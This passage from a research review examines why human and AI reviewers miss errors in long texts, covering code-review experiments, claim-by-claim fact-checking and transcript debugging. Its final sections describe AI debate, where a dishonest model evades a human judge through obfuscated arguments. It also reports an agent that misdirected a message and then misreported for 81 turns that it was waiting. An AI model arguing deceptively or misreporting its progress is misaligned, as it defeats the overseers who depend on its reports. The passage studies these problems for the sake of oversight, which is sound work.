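The number of tokens a model writes while reasoning, before it answers, is equivalent to the time a human reviewer spends. Rodionov and colleagues found that models write fewer reasoning tokens about a problem when unrelated text comes before it.

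Five models attempted 400 mathematics problems at international olympiad level, first with each problem alone and then with a long passage from Shakespeare's plays before it.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare | Change in reasoning | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | −51% | 73.8% | 64.0% |
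| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | −43% | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | −32% | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | −21% | 74.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23,090 | 19,879 | −14% | 82.8% | 80.3% |

Across all five models, the more a model's reasoning shrank, the more accuracy it lost. This is consistent with shorter reasoning causing the mistakes, but five models are too few to prove it. Gemini 3 Flash changed least, and it was also the model whose reasoning version stayed relatively stable on Fan and colleagues' long transcripts.

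The models' reasoning got shorter mainly because they checked less. In Qwen3-32B, which was examined more closely, the reasoning up to the first possible answer was 12% shorter when the Shakespeare text was added, and the reasoning after that answer was 36% shorter. The models briefly dismissed the Shakespeare as irrelevant, and Rodionov and colleagues saw no sign that it had confused them about the problem.

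Another experiment shows that added text itself makes a model stop reasoning sooner. The researchers took almost finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 tokens from that point. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with no added text and 46% of the time with 16,000 added tokens. With the added text, it also used words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often introduce a second check, less often. The reasoning up to the cut was identical in both cases, so only the added text could explain these differences.

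This resembles Baum's second large review, in which developers found fewer defects mostly because they stopped sooner. But the developers may have been tired or in a hurry, which can't be true of a model. It is unclear whether making a model continue would help as much as giving a person more time. When Rodionov and colleagues forced extra checks, these worked less well if the unrelated text was present. Fine-tuning and changing the instructions had only limited effects.

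Shorter reasoning does little harm on easy problems. In a sample of 30 problems, accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard ones. This may be why Domhan and Zhu's models could reliably judge a single sentence when given a whole document, since many translation errors take little reasoning to recognize.

*CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn something from a supplied text and apply it, also suggests that reasoning matters more as texts get longer. Most models solved about 25% to 35% of tasks with texts under 4,000 tokens and 5% to 10% with texts over 32,000. Raising their reasoning setting often made little difference on short texts but helped more of the models on long ones. Longer texts contain more to learn, so length alone doesn't explain the overall decline.

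However, more reasoning doesn't always make an AI evaluator more accurate. On LongJudgeBench, switching on reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's average accuracy from 57.6% to 52.5%. With reasoning on, the model did better on research reports with their original layout and slightly better on creative writing. But its accuracy at judging whether a long chain of reasoning had reached the right answer fell from about 64% to 59%.

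None of the models in Rodionov's experiments was acting as an evaluator, and ignoring the Shakespeare was the right thing to do. An evaluator has to check the additional text, so it should reason more as the text gets longer. If it instead reasons less about each part, it will miss more for the same reason a hurried reviewer does. Researchers could test this by recording how many reasoning tokens an evaluator uses per page and comparing its recall on short and long texts where that number is the same.

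## Tests of smaller portions, better order and extra reviewers for people

Baum's participants found a larger share of the defects in a small change than in large ones, but the small change was also less work. Splitting a 1,200-line change into six pieces still leaves 1,200 lines to read, so the result doesn't show whether splitting helps. To test that, researchers have to give people the same code whole and in pieces.

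### The same change in one piece or two

In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase and colleagues did this with 12 professional developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students. The code came from JPacman, a Java imitation of an arcade game. Participants first added three features to the game to get to know it, then reviewed about 100 lines of changes across seven files. Some of the changes programmed an enemy's behavior, and the rest were a refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does.

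Half of the participants saw all the changes in one pull request, and the other half saw them split into two, one for each purpose. The researchers had planted three defects and set no time limit.

| Outcome | One pull request (14 people) | Two pull requests (14 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
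| Mean review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect.)

Recall was 48% for the whole change and 40% for the split one. Because there were so few participants and they varied so much, the data are compatible with anything from a 26-point fall in recall from splitting to a 12-point rise. If splitting raised recall by 10 points, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in six. An 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 100 people in each group.

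The gap of three defects may not be real. The researchers' timing records account for at most 18 of the 20 finds in the first group. The researchers counted comments that correctly identified a defect, so two comments on the same defect may have counted as two finds.

The result on false alarms is also fragile. The published figures imply that six of the 14 people in one group raised a false alarm, against one of 14 in the other. An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.08. A single researcher decided which comments were false alarms and which were suggestions, so reclassifying a few borderline comments could change the result.

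Still, a plausible reason for the difference is that people reviewing the split change spent more effort looking up related code, as screen recordings showed. One false alarm in the other group was a claim that only one class used a certain method. Checking the other classes would have shown that some of them used it too.

Di Biase and colleagues also found no difference in how well people understood the change, but their questions were easy. For example, they asked whether the purpose of the change included refactoring some methods. People in both groups could answer correctly, so splitting the change could not have improved their scores much.

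Tao and Kim (2015) used harder questions and got a different result in an earlier experiment, which di Biase and colleagues had set out to replicate. Eighteen computer science students reviewed twelve real changes to open-source Java programs. Each student saw six listed file by file and six divided by purpose. The students had to identify what problems a change solved or which edit in a repetitive change broke the pattern. The average score rose from 7.9 with the file list to 9.4 with the divided changes (p = 0.01). The average time also rose, from 36 minutes to 41, though that could be due to chance.

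Tao and Kim's design was better at detecting an effect, because each student worked both ways and differences in skill largely canceled out. But most of their questions tested understanding, and a reviewer can understand a change without noticing what is wrong with it. They also used only the 54 changes, out of 78 tried, that their software had divided the way people would, and a bad split might confuse reviewers.

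Neither experiment tested large changes. The changes in Tao and Kim's experiment averaged 38 changed lines, and di Biase's experiment used 100 lines, well below the 233 and 490 lines in Baum's large changes. They are therefore better tests of whether mixing purposes in one change confuses reviewers than of whether smaller portions prevent overload.

### Changing the order

Reordering keeps the change whole and alters only the sequence in which the reviewer sees its parts. Baum and colleagues expected reviewers to work more efficiently if related parts were close together and information came before the reader needed it, such as a function's definition just before the line that calls it. They had each participant review two large changes, presented in different kinds of order, and compared the number of defects found per hour.

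| Orders compared | People | Median defects per hour, better order | Median defects per hour, worse order | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst that keep each file together | 18 | 8.7 | 5.5 | 0.11 |
| Best and worst that may break files up | 18 | 9.4 | 7.0 | 1.00 |
| Worst that keeps files together and worst that breaks them up | 14 | 11.9 | 12.1 | 0.67 |

The first row looks promising, but in the second, the worse order had the slightly higher mean (9.8 against 9.4). The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 people, but only 50 finished, and problems with the data then forced them to analyze the three groups separately. The experiment is therefore inconclusive and isn't evidence that order doesn't matter.

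When participants compared the two changes they had reviewed, 26 found the one in the worse order more complicated and 13 found the one in the better order more complicated. Bad ordering doesn't seem to have driven people away. Of the 37 people who dropped out, 23 (62%) did so while looking at one of the worse orders, which is close to the worse orders' share of the large reviews that people completed (64%).

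In a controlled experiment described in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), reviewers read test code before the production code it checks. They found more of the defects in the tests and the same share of those in the production code, so reading the tests first seems to have helped.

The experiment by Fregnan and colleagues gives a rough check on whether a good order raises the total number of defects found. Coming last seemed to reduce detection of the corner-case defect more than detection of the missing break. The group that saw the corner case first found 52% of all its defects, and the group that saw it last found 44%. This difference is consistent with a good order helping, but it could easily be due to chance. Putting risky code first helps reviewers find the defects in it, but some of that gain may be offset by defects they miss in the rest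 of the code.

Sorting files by edit size is a simple way to guess which are risky. Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues tested this in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023), using past code reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a programming tool made by their employer, JetBrains. They collected 51,566 reviews and analyzed the 9,475 that had several files and at least one comment on a changed file. They treated files with comments as problematic and calculated how high each order would have placed them.

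One of their measures is 1 divided by the position of the first commented file, so first place scores 1 and second place scores 0.5. The average was 0.49 for random order, 0.54 for alphabetical order and 0.56 for largest edit first. For files in the programming language Kotlin, largest edit first scored 0.54 and alphabetical order 0.45. For files that reviewers had overlooked in the first round and commented on later, there was no significant difference.

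The reviewers had seen the files in alphabetical order, which probably gave that order an advantage. Bagirov and colleagues point out that their figures may therefore understate the benefit of sorting by size. But a file with 200 changed lines offers more to comment on than a file with two, so the larger file would tend to get comments even if its code were no riskier. Nobody in this study reviewed code in the new order, so the study can't show whether people would find more defects by using it.

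In the survey that Rahman and colleagues describe, only 10.2% of developers considered alphabetical order optimal, and 66% asked for related files to appear together or for an order they could customize.

### A second reader, and a fourth

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, tested extra reviewers on a real product, a new compiler at Lucent. For 18 months they randomized how developers inspected its code. Each of the 88 inspections had one, two or four reviewers per team, drawn at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Some code went to one team and some to two. With two teams, the code's author sometimes had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team met.

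The researchers measured real defects found per 1,000 lines. This measure is fairer here than in most workplace records, because random assignment prevented any one arrangement from systematically getting the worst code.

Single reviewers found fewer defects than teams of two, but teams of four found no more than teams of two. Dividing four reviewers into two teams didn't help either, and two people working as separate teams did about as well as two people working together. (Every team read all of the code, so this wasn't a test of giving each person a smaller portion.)

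The evidence against single reviewers comes from only seven inspections. The researchers had agreed to drop any arrangement that put the product at risk, and they dropped this one early. Stopping after poor results tends to exaggerate how poor they are. But inspections found more defects early in the experiment than later, which should have made the single reviewers look better.

It is harder to explain why four reviewers did no better than two. The search formula predicts diminishing returns from extra readers because they increasingly find the same defects. But at Lucent the median overlap between reviewers was zero, so the third and fourth reviewers should have had plenty left to find.

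Porter and colleagues suspected that the meetings were the cause. Reviewers read the code separately, then met to agree on a list of defects. Teams of four discarded a larger share of the individual reports than smaller teams did, and some of the discarded reports may have been correct.

The other likely explanation is chance. A typical unit had about 300 lines and yielded only three or four real defects. Even if every unit had been equally buggy, comparing 26 two-person inspections with 13 four-person ones could easily have missed a difference of a third. The result supports using two reviewers instead of one, but it's weak evidence that adding a third or fourth doesn't help.

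More reviewers also produce more comments to sort through. Only 13% of the issues that Lucent's reviewers noted while preparing turned out to be real defects, and many of the others were about style. Fixing defects between the two teams' inspections brought no clear gain. When each team had two people, this extra step doubled the median wait to 20 working days, although only four inspections were done this way.

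A team can also send a review request to a group instead of naming one person. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (2026) examined over 66,000 revisions to Mozilla's Firefox browser. Group requests were associated with higher review quality and no noticeable loss of speed, and they seemed to spread the work more evenly. Group requests could be an easy way to relieve overloaded reviewers. But the requests weren't randomly assigned, so the changes developers sent to groups may have differed from the ones they sent to individuals.

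### Checklists and guided reading

With a checklist, reviewers still get all the code at once but look for one kind of problem at a time, which should give them less to keep in mind. Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, describes an experiment by Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues at the University of Zurich. Seventy participants reviewed simple and complex code changes with a simple checklist, with a guided checklist that took them through the review step by step, or with no help.

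Checklists helped reviewers find errors more efficiently, but the guided version didn't help with complex changes. Wurzel Gonçalves told Horizons that the guided checklist "limits the individual approach" and that reviewers did better on complex changes with a simple checklist and the freedom to find their own way through the code. The participants had little code review experience, so experts may benefit less.

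Guidance might help most with delocalized defects, by sending the reviewer to the other half of the problem. Dunsmore and colleagues developed a reading technique to do this. Baum and colleagues report that tests of the technique showed no significant effect on the share of defects found, but a later experiment by Abdelnabi and colleagues found that it made reviewers more efficient.

People are also less likely to read through a checklist with many items, according to a warning cited in *Less is More* (2022). The paper suggests that software might one day write a separate checklist for each change.

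### Judging long prose one clause at a time

Researchers have tested small units of prose mainly to make reviewers agree. *LongEval* (2023) examines how people check whether a long summary is faithful to its source. It surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% had no human evaluation of model-written summaries. Others had problems because their annotators disagreed.

*LongEval* had annotators judge small units of each summary, such as single clauses, instead of scoring longer passages. In one comparison, the standard deviation between annotators' scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8.

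This large improvement in consistency doesn't show that the annotators became more accurate, because two annotators who overlook the same false clause still agree. Part of the improvement may also come from asking whether the source supports each clause, which is a fairly definite question. By contrast, two people who have noticed exactly the same errors can still disagree about whether a summary deserves 60 or 80. The result for models that judged translations one sentence at a time is better evidence of accuracy, because that study compared the models' marks with those of experts.

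Judging small units takes more work, which annotators can reduce by judging only a random sample of them. Suppose a summary has 40 clauses, four of them false, and an annotator correctly judges a random 20. About nine times in ten, the estimated error rate will be between 5% and 15%, against a true rate of 10%. Averaged over many summaries, these estimates are good enough to compare two summarizing systems. But on average, half of the false clauses will fall outside the sample, so sampling is not enough to correct a document before publishing it.

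### Breaks and session limits

Workplaces set limits on review sessions more often than they test them. In Porter's experiment at Lucent, reviewers generally kept to a house limit of 300 lines in at most two hours. The limit applied to every arrangement in the experiment, so the results can't show whether it helped. Baum and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Raz and Yaung in which people inspecting designs in industry found a larger share of the defects when they had less to review. That study, too, compared less work with more, so it doesn't show that spreading the same work over two days would help.

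Breaks help people who watch for brief signals, but code stays on the screen, so reviewers can reread it. For reviewers like Baum's, who stopped sooner in their second large review, a break would help if it made them willing to spend longer. To test this, researchers could give a random half of participants a 15-minute break between two large reviews, then record everyone's reading time and recall (the share of defects they found). If recall rose only as much as the extra reading time predicts, a manager could get the same benefit by setting aside more time for review.

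Making review more entertaining doesn't seem to be a substitute for smaller portions, better order or extra reviewers. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 183 students did 915 reviews, some with a tool that turned review into a game. The game had no effect on the quality of the reviews.

### Where to spend the next hour

Someone who organizes code review usually has a fixed number of reviewer-hours, so using more of them on one of these measures leaves fewer for the others. Kemerer and Paulk's records make capping the review rate the best-supported measure, though nobody assigned the programmers' speeds at random. A cap also uses a lot of reviewer time, since a 1,200-line change takes six hours at 200 lines an hour.

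If there is time for a second pass, a different person should probably do it. Lucent's reviewers rarely found the same defects, which suggests that a new reader notices things the first would miss again. The evidence for a second reader is moderate. Assignment was random, but only seven inspections had a single reviewer. The two readers should work separately and then talk, because about 30% of the defects at Lucent first came up in the meetings. They should also hesitate to discard a point that only one of them raised.

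Putting risky parts first takes almost no effort, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. The best evidence is Fregnan's experiment, in which position clearly mattered for one of the two defects. An author who is worried about a particular file can tell the reviewer to start there.

Splitting a change by purpose also takes little effort if the author does it while writing the code, but more if someone has to untangle the change afterwards. There is some evidence that splitting makes changes easier to understand, weak evidence that it reduces false alarms, and none yet that it raises recall. A manager who splits a large change should therefore set aside as many review hours for the pieces as the whole would have needed.

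## Splitting the work for AI evaluators and what splitting misses

Splitting a code change in two did not help the people in di Biase's experiment find more defects, but work can be split much more finely for an AI evaluator. A program can send a model the 40 sentences of a report as 40 separate requests within seconds, which would be impractical with human reviewers. These shorter requests should help if the model misses more in long texts.

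Chunking is one way to do this. Decomposition instead splits the checking itself into small questions, usually one for each factual claim.

### Checking one claim at a time

Much of today's claim-by-claim checking follows a method that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed in *FActScore* to measure the accuracy of short biographies written by language models. One verdict per biography was too crude, because even single sentences often mixed true and false statements (about 40% of ChatGPT's did). So they divided each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and counted how many Wikipedia supported.

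Suppose a report says, "The Harlow trial enrolled 412 patients in 2019. It ended early because of side effects." A claim-by-claim checker would work like this:

1. A model lists the claims: the trial enrolled 412 patients, it enrolled them in 2019, it ended early, and side effects were the reason.
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it stands alone. "It ended early" becomes "The Harlow trial ended early."
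3. A search program looks for evidence about each claim in an encyclopedia, on the web or in a set of source documents.
4. A model reads each claim next to its evidence and judges whether the evidence supports it.
5. The program combines the verdicts, either into a percentage or into a pass or fail for the whole report.

In the original study, people judged the facts, at a cost of $4 per biography. The biographies averaged 110 to 155 words but contained 26 to 41 facts each. Wikipedia supported 42% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58% from ChatGPT and 71% from PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

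Min and colleagues then automated the method and came within 2% of the human scores. An accurate score doesn't show that the checker found every error, because its mistakes can cancel out. If it wrongly passes ten false facts and wrongly fails ten true ones, the percentage is still exactly right.

They also found that claims later in a biography were less accurate. So a person who checks only the opening of a model's answer will probably overestimate the accuracy of the rest.

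Checking 40 facts separately can take up to 40 searches and 40 judgments, and later systems have tried to reduce this work. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several of them. FaStFact skips the search for some claims when the model's confidence in them is already high. VeriFastScore removes much of the splitting, at least for producing an overall score, by using a small model trained to extract and judge all the claims in roughly a single pass. Its scores correlate strongly with those of the slower system it imitates.

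### Errors that the split introduces

Taking a claim out of its paragraph can change its meaning. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that, as of 2026, France has 64.5 million people, excluding its overseas departments. If the claim is shortened to "France has a population of 64.5 million", it loses the year and the exclusion, and a judge who finds a figure that includes the overseas departments will call it wrong. But if all the details stay in one claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim fail.

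Liu and colleagues keep the core claim and attach the year and the exclusion as separate labels, each of which can be right or wrong. On 157 biographies, their scores were slightly closer to human scores than those of two other systems. With their main model, the average error was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 8.5 and 9.0 for the other two.

Splitting can also add a claim the author never made, or drop one that may be wrong, as *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) points out. Dropping a claim is more dangerous because no later step will check it. In an example from *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024), a system that extracts only verifiable claims left out the whole last sentence of a paragraph about a Russian fighter jet.

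Splitting errors do more damage with some splitting methods than with others. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, examined 120 splits by hand and found faults in 11, mostly minor. Correcting them changed the scores by an average of 0.006 across all 120. But when Hu and colleagues had a model review and repair FActScore-style splits of ChatGPT's answers, accuracy rose from 58% to 67%. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no work establishing when splitting a claim is guaranteed to preserve its truth.

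### When splitting helps

The case for splitting is that a judge may approve a compound claim after finding evidence for only part of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this error repeatedly among its system's mistakes, in cases where the system had not split a complex statement.

But *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small fact-checking model of the same name, found that splitting barely changed GPT-4's results and made the check two to four times as expensive. Hu and colleagues tested several splitting methods with several judging models to explain such conflicting findings. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%.

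| Text | Judging model | No splitting | VeriScore's split | FActScore's split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia, about 34 tokens | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Claims from Wikipedia, about 34 tokens | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, about 67 tokens | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, about 67 tokens | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

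On the short Wikipedia claims, splitting could help the weak judge but hurt the strong one. On the longer answers, VeriScore's split into about five claims helped a little, while FActScore's split into about nine did not. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that simpler claims are easier to judge, but each additional claim adds another chance of a bad search result or a bad split. A strong judge gains little from simpler claims, and the extra mistakes still reduce its accuracy.

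They tested this by joining one to nine claims from Bing Chat's answers and splitting the result into a fixed number of parts. They scored the verdicts with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines recall and false alarms. For a single claim, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For nine joined claims, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

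Part of the drop in F1 from 0.94 to 0.62 without splitting may come from how F1 is calculated rather than from length. One false claim makes the whole combination unsupported, so joining claims changes how common each verdict is, which affects F1. The comparison between different splits of the same material avoids this problem. It suggests that splitting helps once there is enough to split, as long as the parts don't outnumber the original claims.

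These tests used old models as judges, and the strongest models of late 2026 should have less trouble with a short compound claim. If Hu and colleagues are right about the trade-off, splitting should now help mainly with longer texts.

### Each claim needs its own evidence

Evidence matters as much as length. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complex rumors from Twitter, now X, into 1,169 smaller claims. People then marked whether each smaller claim was true and which sentences in news articles bore on it.

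A model scored an F1 of 0.56 when it judged the true and false rumors whole. Splitting the rumors into small claims raised the score to 0.63 when each claim came with its own evidence and the correct verdict. When each claim came with the correct verdict but the same block of evidence, the model scored 0.59, and this gain over 0.56 could be due to chance.

Real systems won't reach 0.63, because that score came from a model that was given the correct verdicts on the parts, which are most of the answer. Without those verdicts, the score fell to 0.55 even with separate evidence. When a model predicted the verdicts, the score was 0.60 with separate evidence and 0.43 with repeated evidence. A judge that often answered "unverified" did less harm than its weak accuracy suggested, since a wrong verdict on one part can mislead the final judgment more than a missing one.

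Splitting did not help on two other datasets, where the model had repeated evidence and no verdicts on the parts. It made no clear difference when the model checked claims about COVID-19, and it lowered F1 from 0.76 to 0.69 on a larger mixed set. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) also found that models checked numerical claims less well after splitting, because some of the smaller questions led them to reason about side issues.

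A final check against the full claim can recover some of the accuracy lost by splitting it. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, had small models split claims rigidly into who, what, when, where, why and how, and look for evidence on each. On one test, this cut a model's accuracy from 89% to 61%. Asking the model to reconsider its verdict against the whole claim raised accuracy to 79%. In the ten comparisons where splitting had lowered accuracy, this step recovered about half of the loss.

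Dey and Collomosse call one cause of the loss "patchwork". One article confirms who was involved, another confirms where and a third confirms when, but the three articles describe different events.

### Tracing errors through an agent's transcript

A transcript is harder to split than a biography, because a step may be wrong only because of an instruction given a hundred steps earlier. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks each step alongside a shortened history. It searches the transcript of a failed task for the critical error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed.

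A model first writes a medium summary and a very brief summary of every step. When it checks step 80, it receives the task instructions and step 80 in full, medium summaries of steps 78 and 79, and brief summaries of all earlier steps. The model may report an error only if it can quote both the wrong statement and the instruction or earlier result it conflicts with.

The system then checks whether the agent later corrected each error. It also checks whether the error left a lasting effect, such as an order that nobody can cancel, or used up more than half of the run before the agent recovered. The system discards errors without such effects, and a model chooses the critical error from those that remain.

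Following errors forward makes sense because failed transcripts contain many harmless mistakes. Qi and colleagues examined 50 failed transcripts by hand and found 381 errors, almost eight per transcript, but only one critical error in each. The agents had repaired 62% of the non-critical errors.

| Method | Average over seven datasets | Coding tasks averaging 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, asked directly | 25.7% | 17.4% |
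| Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked directly | 31.3% | 17.4% |
| AgentDebugger, the best earlier multi-step system | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| TRAJDEBUG, using Qwen3-235B | 34.1% | 24.4% |

Each score is the share of transcripts in which a method named exactly the right step. TRAJDEBUG scored 8.4 percentage points higher than the same model asked directly, and it also beat stronger models on average. On the longest transcripts in all the datasets, it still scored above 20%, while the best alternative fell to about 14%.

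This comparison somewhat overstates TRAJDEBUG's advantage, because the models asked directly were given transcripts cut off to fit. When Qi and colleagues removed the summaries from TRAJDEBUG and cut off the history in the same way, its average on two datasets fell from 38.6% to 17.6%. So summarizing distant steps is much better than discarding them, but the test doesn't compare summaries with a complete transcript. The gain on the long coding tasks, from 15 correct answers out of 86 to 21, could be luck.

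Finding the exact step may not matter much for fixing the problem. When an agent retried its failed tasks with TRAJDEBUG's diagnosis, its overall success rate rose from 78% to 89%. When the diagnosis came from simply asking the same model directly, the rate rose to 87%.

TRAJDEBUG's main limitation for oversight is that it starts with transcripts already known to have failed. Someone monitoring agents has to find the bad transcripts among many good ones, and these tests don't measure how often the system would flag an agent that had done nothing wrong.

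### Forty chances to raise a false alarm

Suppose a flawless report is split into 40 pieces, and an evaluator wrongly flags 2% of sound pieces. If the mistakes are independent, the evaluator will raise at least one false alarm in 55% of such reports (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). To keep that figure at 2%, it could wrongly flag only about 0.05% of sound pieces, or one in 2,000.

A 2% rate of wrong flags lowers a percentage score such as FActScore by at most two points, however long the text is. The same rate matters a great deal if one failed claim fails the whole report. *MiniCheck* used that rule when it tested splitting. Hu and colleagues used a kind of average instead, because under that rule a single mistake by the judge can decide the outcome.

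The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. *It's All Training* (2026) scores answers fact by fact and, in its statistics, treats facts about the same subject as correlated. If a search brings up the wrong person's page, the judge may reject 15 true claims at once. When false alarms cluster like this, fewer reports contain one, but the average stays at 0.8 per report.

An evaluator can avoid false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before it flags a piece, but it will then miss more real errors. The signal detection model from the discussion of proofreading gives a rough estimate of how many more. In the table, d′ measures how well the evaluator can tell faulty pieces from sound ones.

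| d′ | Recall at 2% false alarms per piece | Recall at 0.05%, one pass | Recall at 0.05%, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 10% | 25% |
| 3 | 83% | 39% | 70% |
| 4 | 97% | 76% | 95% |

The last column shows the benefit of a second pass on flagged pieces. The first pass wrongly flags 2% of sound pieces, and the second wrongly confirms 2.5% of those flags, so 0.05% of sound pieces end up wrongly flagged. With a d′ of 3, recall is 70%, compared with 39% for a single pass with the same false-flag rate. The second pass adds little work, because the first pass flags fewer than one piece on average in a flawless 40-piece report.

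These figures assume that the second pass's mistakes are independent of the first's. The same model reading the same claim with the same evidence will often repeat its first answer, so the second pass should use a different model, a new search or more of the surrounding text. The second pass also can't catch an error that the first pass missed.

### Errors that no single piece contains

Other errors can't be detected when the text is split, however good the evaluator is. The trial report from the discussion of proofreading lists 412 patients on one page and 421 on another, and an evaluator that sees only one page at a time can't see the contradiction. Checking each number against outside evidence can still catch the error, because at least one of them must be wrong. But for an unpublished trial there may be no outside evidence, which leaves the contradiction as the only sign of the error.

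Even with good evidence, checking facts one at a time can miss errors in how they are combined. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, had models write biographies of people who share a name with someone else. One biography said that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football coach. The biography gets a FActScore of 100% because Wikipedia supports each fact in it, although the man it describes never existed.

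Chiang and Lee's remedy is to group the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, then check each group against a single person's page. This lowered the scores of two of the models they tested by 8% to 16%. They chose ambiguous names on purpose, so ordinary biographies should mix facts about different people far less often.

Splitting hides omissions more completely, because a missing claim never gets onto the list to be checked. A biography that leaves out a fraud conviction scores no worse on FActScore, and a model can raise its score by writing less. Liu and colleagues describe how the fact-checking system SAFE also compares the number of supported facts with a target. This discourages very short answers, but 40 trivial facts would meet the target as well as 40 important ones.

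Harm can also build up over many ordinary steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working in a simulated company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for an answer. Each report looks reasonable on its own. An evaluator would have to connect the reports with the renaming and the misdirected message to see that no answer was coming.

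Wang and colleagues used the model Claude to annotate 95 failed runs. In the typical run, the original fault came 18% of the way through, and the visible failure followed about two-thirds of the run later. Cutting such a run in half would put the fault and the failure in different pieces. In 72% of the runs, something in the transcript contradicted the error before the failure, but the agents usually did nothing about it. An evaluator that reads the whole transcript could use that evidence. These percentages depend on Claude's judgment, since it did all the annotation.

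### Overlap and a final look at the whole

Overlapping the chunks preserves context that would otherwise be lost near the cuts. Liu and colleagues do something similar when extracting claims from a long document. They give the model the previous chunk as context so that it can identify what words like "it" refer to.

Overlapping the chunks does little to bring distant parts together. In the earlier example, four chunks of 10 parts kept 180 of the 780 pairs together. If each chunk instead starts five parts after the previous one, there are seven chunks, which together contain 255 pairs. Every part now appears with its immediate neighbors, but the evaluator reads 75% more text and about two-thirds of all pairs still never appear together.

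A more thorough approach would send every possible pair of the original four chunks to the evaluator. That takes six requests and three times the reading, and it covers all 780 pairs. It still misses an error that needs evidence from three chunks, and the number of requests rises quickly with the number of chunks, reaching 780 for 40 chunks.

A final pass over the whole text can catch contradictions, omissions and harm that builds up gradually, because the evaluator has all the evidence in front of it. But it also brings back the long input that splitting was meant to avoid. The pass should work best if its task is narrow. The evaluator doesn't have to verify every figure after the claim-by-claim check, so it can look only for conflicting statements, missing required content, and steps that add up to something the instructions forbid. To find omissions, it also needs a list of what the text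 should contain.

A shorter version of the text can help here, such as the list of extracted claims or TRAJDEBUG's step summaries. But a summary may leave out the detail that shows the contradiction. Domhan and Zhu's remedy is instead to supply the full text and ask about one sentence at a time, which keeps the context but requires far more reading.

### When nobody can find the flawed step

In the cases so far, the author wasn't trying to defeat the check. An author who knows the evaluator will split an argument can choose the pieces to make a flaw hard to find.

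This is a problem for AI debate, a proposal for supervising models whose work is too complex for people to check directly. Two models argue in front of a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how one model might write a large code change while the other, the critic, looks for faults. The critic says a function returns the wrong value. The first model walks through the function, and the critic disputes one call to a library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is in use, which the judge can look up without reading the code.

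If every round halves the part in dispute, ten rounds narrow a 1,000-step argument to a single step. Length would then hardly matter to the judge. But in every round, the critic has to know which half contains the flaw.

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, which arises when the critic doesn't know where the flaw in an argument is. The standard example uses the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors.

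A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. To support this, it divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which, so it has to guess. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into ten smaller ones. After enough rounds, the judge checks one candidate, finds that it doesn't divide the number, and rules for the dishonest debater.

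The judge can't accept the honest debater's complaint that there must be a flaw somewhere on its own, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the problem also appeared in earlier debate experiments, so it isn't confined to number theory.

### Betting on the parts

In prover-estimator debate, the prover still breaks the argument into smaller claims, but the critic, now called the estimator, only gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, and in the last round human judgment settles what is true. The prover's reward is larger the further off the estimate was, but only if the prover named the right direction.

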